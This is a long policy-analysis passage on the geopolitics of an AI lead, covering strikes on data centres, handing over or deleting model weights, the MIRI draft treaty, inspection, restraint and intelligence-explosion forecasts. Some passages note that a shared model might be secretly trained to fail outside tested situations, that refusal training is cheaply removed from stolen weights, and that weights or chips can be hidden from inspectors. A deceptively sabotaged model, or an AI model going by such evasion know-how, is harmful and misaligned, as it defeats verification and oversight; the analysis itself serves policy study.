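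Attacks can make a government more determined, as the raid on Osirak seems to have done in Iraq. A country that lost a data centre to a foreign missile might take over its AI companies, move the work to protected sites and shut out inspectors. Voters who had been indifferent to the AI race might start to support it. An attack could achieve the intended delay but leave the target country more secretive and even less willing to share.

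Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, which is the largest difference between those cases and an attack on a nuclear-armed AI leader. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China's first test, and decided against it. Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but also held back. A nuclear-armed AI leader could respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, as a lagging nuclear power could in Fearon's account.

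That protection has limits. In 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to damage nuclear-capable bombers at Russian airfields, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries had already been at war for more than three years, so one more attack changed less than it would have in peacetime. Delaney similarly expects attacks on American data centres to seem less extreme if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller thinks there must be some level of sabotage too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, but neither the attacker nor the leading country is likely to know that level in advance.

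## Handing over or destroying an AI system, and proving it

Attackers can destroy a data centre, but only the leader can hand over an AI system or open its records so others can check that the system is gone. If it agreed to do so, its engineers could meet some demands in an afternoon, but other demands would take years. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume full cooperation.

| Demand | What the leader does | Time to carry out | What outsiders can check | Main way to evade it |
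|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stops large training runs | Hours to stop, months to set up inspection | Whether known data centres are training models | Hidden chips, better methods |
| Access | Lets foreigners use the system over a network | Days to weeks | Whether the service works | Offering a weaker model |
| Copy of the weights | Sends a file | Hours to days | How well the model performs | Sending an older or altered model |
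| Know-how | Teaches foreign researchers | Months to years | Whether they can train a model themselves | Leaving out what matters |
| Joint project | Puts chips, staff and research under shared control | Probably years | Most of what happens inside the project | A second, secret project |
| Destruction | Deletes the weights and scraps the chips | Hours for the files, months for the chips | Which chips are gone | Keeping a copy |

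### Sharing the system

Access over a network is the easiest form of sharing to arrange and to withdraw. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the company proposed adding roughly 70 more, White House officials objected, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The officials were worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic had too little compute to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work.

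On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreigner, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. Companies outside the approved list still needed an export licence, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

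The episode shows that a foreign ministry or bank that relied on access to models like these could lose it overnight, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Foreign users would probably also have to wait behind the leading country's own agencies when compute is short. The episode is not evidence that any foreign government had asked for the models themselves.

A copy of the weights removes that dependence. A model with a trillion weights can fit in a two-terabyte file, which takes about half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit connection. The recipient then needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of them just to hold one copy of the model, and many more to serve a whole country.

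Building the next model is much harder. If the leader has 16 times as much compute, as IFP estimates for the American labs, a successor that it trains in three months would take the recipient four years with the same methods. The two sides would have equally good models only until the leader finished that successor. For the copy to be as useful to the recipient as the original is to the leader, the leader would also have to hand over about 47% of its chips, so that each side had half of their combined compute.

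The recipient could test the model it received, but the tests would not reveal whether the leader had kept a better one. The leader might also have trained the model to fail in situations the tests did not cover. Sharing would be risky for the leader too. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Every government that received a copy could do this, and so could anyone who stole one.

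Know-how would help the recipient build its own successor systems, but the leader's researchers would have to teach it in person. They could answer politely and leave out the details that matter, as BASF's chemists did. The only convincing test is for the recipient to train a comparable model by itself, which it might not be able to do for years if it is short of chips.

In a joint project, foreign staff would work beside the leader's researchers every day and learn much more than visiting inspectors could. They would also see each new model as it was built, so the recipients would not fall behind again after the first handover. But the governments would first have to agree on who directs the project, who can veto its decisions and where the chips are kept. Washington would also have to buy out the companies that own most of the chips, or compel them to take part. A leader that accepted all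 of this could still secretly run a second project with researchers it had kept off the joint one.

### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

Inspectors can watch an engineer erase every copy of a model they are shown, but copies they don't know about could remain. If they search for hidden copies and find none, they have established only that there are none in the places they looked. Patell and Guest, drawing on work by Ben Harack and colleagues, note that negative claims about AI are especially hard to verify, and "no copy exists" is such a claim. Even leaders who had honestly destroyed every copy would struggle to prove it, as Iraq did after it destroyed its weapons without witnesses.

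Controls therefore aim at compute, because inspectors can count chips and find large data centres. A government that kept the weights but lost its chips could not run many copies of the model or train a better one.

A country that hid a copy of a model could still run it on a small scale. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power and memory, without inspection. That many H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. This is too little for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes per weight, but enough at one byte per weight, and developers often compress models that far with little loss of quality. A hidden copy on a small cluster could not replace a country's research workforce, but it might still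 find flaws in an enemy's computer networks.

### How long rebuilding would take

Suppose the leader deletes every copy of the system, and other states remove nine-tenths of its compute. Its researchers would still remember how they built the system and could train it again. If the original training run took three months, repeating it on the remaining tenth of the compute would take 30 months.

The researchers can finish sooner by waiting before they start the training run. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. If the researchers waited a year, the 30-month run would take only 10 months, and they would finish 22 months after the deletion. If they waited two years, they would finish later, after about 27 months.

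The same calculation shows how much is gained by removing more of the compute:

| Compute left | Time to rebuild if methods stop improving | Best wait if they improve threefold a year | Time to rebuild, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 1 year | 22 months |
| 1% | 25 years | 3 years | 47 months |
| 0.1% | 250 years | 5 years | 72 months |

Destroying nine-tenths of the remaining chips adds only about two years to the delay each time if methods keep improving, but makes the delay ten times as long if they stop improving. Destroying chips therefore causes a lasting delay only if research also stops, including research in other countries that the leader can read.

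These figures assume steady progress, but progress can come in jumps. According to the study behind the threefold estimate, a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An improvement of that size soon after the deletion would cut the 30-month run to about four months. But researchers who had lost most of their chips might find new methods more slowly, since they need chips to test them.

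The MIRI draft estimates that if governments scrapped all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. But if the computation needed for a training run kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and a run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about two. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that long, especially with so few chips to experiment on, but this possibility is why the draft restricts research even though its designers dislike doing so.

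### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition, could each veto decisions of the technical body that would run the inspections. The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model.

1. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP are banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times that amount.
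2. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
3. Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to improve a model they trained before the agreement.
4. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an international airport. It updates its list of chips every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any.
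5. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the banned level. A government that hid a hundred such clusters could reach it in about a week if the links between them were fast enough. The coalition would search for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, spying, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. MIRI expects large data centres to be easy to find because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. The American government could take chips from their private owners if it paid compensation.

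Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were being used for, because running an existing model is allowed but training a large new one is not. MIRI thinks inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because devices that monitor chips remotely are at an early stage and a chip's owner could probably get around them. To check compliance with the research ban, the coalition would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so the task is large but not hopeless.

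The draft is much better suited to a freeze than to disarming a leader, because it limits training and leaves existing models in use. MIRI concedes that if a model could already do catastrophic harm, governments would also have to control how people run it, and that this would take more intrusive measures than the draft contains. This would apply to a dominant AI capability. The coalition also could not recall weights that developers have already published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the banned level, and anyone can download many of them.

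MIRI also says the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with milder measures to build confidence. The 120 days would begin only once the agreement took effect.

### Doubts about inspection

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that any such inspection can work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking one exposes the other. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but to check what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it. That could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that copying the nuclear inspectorate for AI is "fundamentally flawed".

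The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by counting chips, which does not require anyone to read a model. But for any training run above 10²² FLOP, it requires all of the code and data. Inspectors would examine these under supervision and could not take away any storage devices, but they could remember what they read. A complete shutdown would be easier to check than a limit, because an inspector can see that a building has no power without learning anything about the models that ran there. However, it would also shut down any AI services that hospitals and banks ran in the same building.

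Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Its members might run military systems on separate hardware or mark them in ways that others could detect. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

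The cartel would help rivals see what the leader's armed forces were doing with AI, but it would not take away the lead. Vaynman and Volpe also assume the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time. A state far ahead would have less reason to accept the cartel's rules.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call meaningful verification against a hostile government "almost impossible". The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector counting equipment would find no difference. They argue that weights, computing time and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it. They think the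 United States should deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools and access to rented compute, and move as fast as it can.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote their article's case against verification. The case is strongest on weights, which are easy to hide, and weaker on chips. As evidence that chip controls leak, the article cites smuggling and Chinese customers renting American chips over the internet, but these leaks would weaken the export controls it recommends as much as they would weaken a treaty. Inspectors with a right to enter data centres should also find diverted chips more easily than customs officers who see only the paperwork.

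### Keeping the capability under restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could keep a dominant AI capability without provoking an attack. Under a policy they call restraint, it would bind itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy. They see this as self-interest, since even a war that the United States won would do it great harm. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other policies, but don't claim it is the best one.

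The difficulty is making the promise believable. One method is a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for a government that meant to break its word. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds:

- A government ties its hands when it will pay only if it breaks the promise. A public pledge does this by putting its reputation at risk.
- It sinks a cost when it pays at once and never gets the money back.
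- It pays in instalments when it accepts a future expense that it can't avoid, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.
- It accepts a reducible cost when it pays at once but can recover the payment by behaving well, as with a deposit.

Sunk costs and instalments fail here because they don't change what the government will want to do later. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 50 and would lose 10 in a war if its rivals attacked first. It would accept a sunk cost of 20 to look peaceful, because it could then dominate its rivals and still come out 30 ahead. A deposit of 20 fails too, since the government could forfeit it and still come out 30 ahead. The deposit has to be larger than the whole value of domination. With a deposit of 60, for example, domination would leave the government 10 worse off.

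Two problems with a leader's promises make such a penalty hard to arrange. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty of 60 today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that the government's intentions could change. Appointing officials with a record of restraint does little about either. A deposit at least helps with the second, because a later government would lose it too.

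Their most concrete idea for a deposit is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise. Money would have to be returned eventually, and an aggressive government could wait until then. Chips wouldn't have to be returned, because the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and go on using them over a network. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The host could also count the chips itself, without sending inspectors to the United States.

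Nobody knows how many chips would be enough. The United States might seize them back by force, although it would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. It might also stop needing the chips after using them for a few years to design new weapons. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI could not make more of them.

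The other method is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of attacking. The United States might build AI systems that can't design weapons capable of overwhelming another country, or that refuse to. However, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that does only harmless research may still make discoveries with military uses or help build a successor without the same limits. Other countries would have to believe both that the systems they knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Proving that there are no others is as hard as proving that every copy of a system has been deleted, and checking it would mean tracking much of the compute in the United States.

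Weapons could also carry limits. "Active shields" would fire only in response to an attack, and another mechanism would automatically disable important American data centres if the United States struck first. Both would have to resist deception, since an American government that wanted to attack could try to make its own weapons register an enemy strike that hadn't happened. Patell and Guest regard these ideas and escrow as speculative and far outside current policy.

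More ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. One earlier bill on the use of force covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might do neither.

None of this would reassure a rival that was certain of being overpowered, but Patell and Guest expect restraint to work better on a rival that was unsure. In the small model of preventive war, when war brought only small losses, the lagging state attacked once it put its chance of being overpowered above about 19%. If its estimate started at 30%, a promise it only half believed would lower that to 15%, and it would no longer attack. The promise might not have to be permanent, since a rival that expected to catch up would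 need protection only until it did.

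## How fast an AI lead could grow

A rival that expects to catch up can accept a temporary promise, but catching up may get harder every month. Analysts usually measure an AI lead in months, and by that measure the United States is about seven to nine months ahead of China. Even if the lead stayed at seven months, the gap in capability between the two countries might grow enormously, because the leader could come to make more progress in seven months than it now makes in several years.

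### Why a fixed lag can become a wider gap

Suppose one number, *A*, measures a country's AI capability, and the follower always reaches the leader's current level six months later. If *A* doubles every four months, six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader stays about 2.8 times as capable as the follower for as long as both grow at this rate. If *A* doubles every two months, the same lag makes the leader 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times.

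An intelligence explosion, meaning a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so that progress feeds on itself, would keep shortening the doubling time. A simple formula for this is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

where *k* is a constant. Each time *A* doubles, its growth per month becomes four times as large. The solution is *A* = 1/(*kx*), where *x* is the time left before the curve runs away to infinity. A follower on the same curve has *x* + lag left, so the ratio between the two is

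(*x* + lag) / *x*

The table applies this to a six-month lag.

| Months left for the leader (*x*) | Time until the leader's next doubling | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 months | 1.25 |
| 12 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 months | 2 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 3 |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 7 |

The ratio takes nine months to rise from 1.5 to 3 and only two more to reach 7. Most of the time other governments have to act would pass while the lead still looked modest. A year before runaway growth, the accelerating leader has a smaller lead than one whose capability doubles steadily every four months.

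The formula must fail before *x* reaches zero, because capability cannot grow to infinity. Chips and electricity are limited, experiments take time, and researchers may run out of easy improvements. If the leader's progress stops with one month left on the curve, the leader is seven times as capable as the follower. The follower keeps improving, so the ratio falls to 4 after three months and to 1 after six. The leader therefore has half a year to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one.

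The follower may not stay on the same curve either. It could shorten its lag by copying the leader, or fall further behind because it has fewer chips. There is also no agreed unit for *A*, and a country whose AI scores seven times higher on some scale does not have seven times the military power.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom divides the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence into three speeds, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He also gives a general equation:

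rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies the effort itself, optimization power rises in proportion to *A*. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is then exponential, and a fixed time lag between leader and follower gives a fixed ratio between their capabilities. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *A*, growth is linear and the ratio shrinks towards 1. Growth follows the accelerating formula only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, or if effort rises faster than *A*.

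A six-month lead would matter little in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the leader would finish before the follower had properly begun. KatjaGrace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, another guide to Bostrom's book, that leading projects in some historical races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Gaps of that size matter most in a moderate takeoff, when other states might have time to respond but could easily waste it.

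In a reply included in the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a budget of $1 billion would still be smaller than the world's armed forces after a 1,000-fold rise in productivity. To outcompete everyone else, it would need a rise of about 10,000-fold, and even then it would produce $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output.

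Christiano thinks that if a company became economically dominant without a sudden jump, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than to let it take over the world. He accepts that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people. For example, a company might go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if the kind of research it was good at suddenly became far more valuable than everything else.

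His numbers are less reassuring now than they were in 2014. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold rise to produce $10 trillion. And outsiders can't seize a nuclear-armed state's dominant project the way a government can seize a company.

### Models of an intelligence explosion

Current models of an intelligence explosion often focus on software, because developers can improve algorithms much faster than they can build chip factories. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles the effort going into the next improvement. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software quality takes 2 to the power of (1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

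| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What happens after a first doubling of four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Progress slows down |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | The curve runs away after about three years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | The curve runs away after about 14 months |

The formula *kA*² is the extreme case, in which improvements never become harder to find. Nobody has measured *r* when AI does all of a company's research, because no company has reached that point yet. The value of *r* would also fall if researchers needed ever larger experiments, because a sudden increase in AI researchers would leave more of them sharing the same chips.

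Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. If that is right, rivals would face many new technologies at once, not just a better AI model.

A leader might not need an explosion of this kind. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, use of AI, hardware and, in some versions, capital. A country that uses AI more widely learns more from using it, which improves the technology. It also earns more, which pays for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations, early leads fade under some conditions, but under others even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

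He also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. Once an intelligence explosion is under way, intervention usually has little effect, but a lead based on wider use and reinvestment can still be delayed or avoided. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up early nuclear work under American pressure, are consistent with acting early. But the model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that its owners never lose control of it, so it describes possible kinds of race and does not predict which will occur.

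### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Recent economic growth has been roughly exponential, and if two economies grow at the same rate, one that is eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do most work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

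He uses the same kind of curve as the formula for *A*, in which the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. The country's share rises to 67% when half of its time to runaway has passed, 86% after nine-tenths of that time, and 98% after 99% of it.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. The United States now has about 25%, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level by itself through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Its share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if its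 output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be 73%.)

No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that an abrupt end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had started with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half, and it would recover quickly if its economy then doubled at least once a year. It could instead threaten to end trade to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead without the loss, or it could cut its trade ties gradually.

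Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the technology. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it could do so only with a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps alongside allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, or after a small group had seized power at home.

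A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth and the rest is available only in space. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, and its rivals would have strong reasons to try to stop it. This also seems too far off to shorten the time rivals have to respond in the first years of an AI lead.

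Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion he gives for the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, his estimate for the period soon after AGI, the same growth would take nine years. He later decided that the relevant starting point was the end of a software explosion, when AI would be much better at designing robots. That makes the company's success more plausible, though he still thought it would probably fail.

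### The dispute over leaks and trade

Daniel Kokotajlo, Davidson's main critic, thinks a much smaller country could outgrow the rest. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) had already argued from historical cases that a project could win without a sudden takeoff. He later acknowledged a big mistake in that argument and never published the revision he had planned, so his objections to Davidson need other support.

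Kokotajlo objects that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit once AI systems did the sensitive work.

Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, so they could also copy faster. He also thought that technology spreads more through products and publications than through spies. Kokotajlo answered that AI from six months earlier might be far too weak to keep up during an explosion. Davidson partly agreed, and estimated that in a very fast explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly.

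They still disagreed about what would happen when software progress slowed. Davidson thought followers would then obtain equally good AI and might have years to catch up while countries built new factories. Kokotajlo expected factory-building to begin during the explosion and move so fast that the leader would already be out of reach. He calculated that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed is like a military lead of 50 years.

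Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the leader would depend on trade. Davidson expects the leader to need companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch to working for the AI company. Davidson answered that ASML's suppliers took many years to produce what is in its factories, so replacing them would take months even with much better AI.

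The dispute depends mostly on how large the software explosion is and how soon robots can build more robots. Even Kokotajlo says the leader would outgrow everyone else only if they neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo, and he isn't sure an embargo would work. In his scenario, pressure from other states could still matter, but they would have very little time to apply it, so they have a reason to act early.

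### What the measurements showed in 2026

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

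In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months. These rates make a large difference to what a seven-month lag means:

| Time for the horizon to double | Leader's horizon relative to that of a follower seven months behind |
|---|---|
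| 196 days | 2.1 times as long |
| 4 months | 3.4 times as long |
| 89 days | 5.2 times as long |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore can't reliably measure the best models, just when it would be most useful to know whether progress is accelerating. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clearly scored results. A model that succeeds half the time on such problems may be much less useful in a laboratory or a war, where goals are vaguer and failures are more serious.

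Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has been fairly steady, at around 14 to 16 points a year. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

One step up followed by steady growth fits a single improvement in training methods better than it fits a self-sustaining explosion. AI companies were also spending far more on chips each year, so some of the progress came from that spending rather than from AI improving itself. But the index can't rule out an explosion in its early stages, because its points have no natural unit and, in the formula, the ratio between leader and follower hardly changes until the final year.

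Followers' minimum capability also rises with the leader's, as long as somebody keeps publishing open-weight models about six months behind the frontier. But a leader with a dangerous system would probably keep it in-house, so the gap between publicly released models could stay at six months while the leader's actual lead grew.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies report much faster change inside their own laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

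A rise from 1% to 26% in six months in the share of research work done by AI may have only a modest effect on the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 80% it would go 5 times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last and probably hardest part of the work, so a company could report steady progress in automation for years before its research suddenly sped up.

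OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an outside study, tested AI agents on research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that judging which results to trust was still a bottleneck.

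### Fast and slow forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. One reason to take these companies' forecasts seriously is that they can see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and governments believe that very powerful AI is close.

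The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expectations of much slower progress. If AGI arrives this century, its median expert expects it in 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a top professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

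AGI's arrival date is a poor guide to how fast a lead would grow afterwards. AGI might arrive in 2050 and lead to superintelligence in six months, or arrive in 2028 and improve slowly because chips were scarce. Early arrival would still make coercion harder, because governments would have less time to prepare.

### From AI capability to usable power

A better AI model gives its owner designs and plans, not finished weapons. Fearon makes this argument most fully in Kreps and colleagues' volume. Even if AGI found a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, he writes, people would still have to build the factories, train the armed forces and make thousands of small decisions. Officials and companies with conflicting interests would make many of those decisions. Robots might speed up some of this work, but someone would have to build them first.

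In combat, the enemy would also see the leader's inventions and try to counter them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Ukraine, where each side has answered new drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. An army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of replacement equipment, so factory output would limit what it could achieve. Weisiger also notes that even brilliant plans can be risky. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had reacted faster. Better intelligence might have identified the best plan without removing its risk.

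These limits make a lead of a few weeks much less dangerous than a lead of several years, because the leader has to hold its advantage long enough to build something with it. The limits would weaken over time if AI improved factories as well as plans.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. In a rapid intelligence explosion, those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond human ability. Supporters of this view expect new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could leave a rival completely unable to retaliate.

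Fearon objects that if people can assume AGI has any power the laws of physics allow, no defence is ever good enough and no policy makes sense. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do. It could not predict a coin toss that a general made in private to choose a line of attack, or reliably forecast a war that depended on countless small events it had no information about.

A cyberattack on nuclear command systems looks easier than finding and destroying every submarine and mobile launcher. Fearon replies that states already keep much of their command equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it further. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before they were restored. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of leaders or officers, but he considers this fanciful.

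The leader would need extraordinary confidence to attack a rival's nuclear forces. An attack that destroyed 99% of a rival's 600 warheads would leave six, enough to destroy several cities. Fearon concludes that a larger economy no longer lets a country conquer a rival with secure nuclear forces. In a discussion of Davidson's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even very advanced states.

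Davidson accepted that his essay should have dealt with nuclear weapons. He answered that a country with such a large economic lead would probably also gain, at some point, a technological lead large enough to remove its rivals' ability to strike back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also disputes that deterrence is secure, noting that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and claims that the advantage of reaching AGI first invalidates the logic of mutual destruction. But that argument assumes an almost unlimited first-mover advantage, which Fearon disputes.

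*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose AI was only slightly worse. The leader would need to be several generations ahead, which would happen only if each generation made the next much easier to build. If progress were steady, followers could still use their somewhat older AI to protect their networks and hide their weapons.

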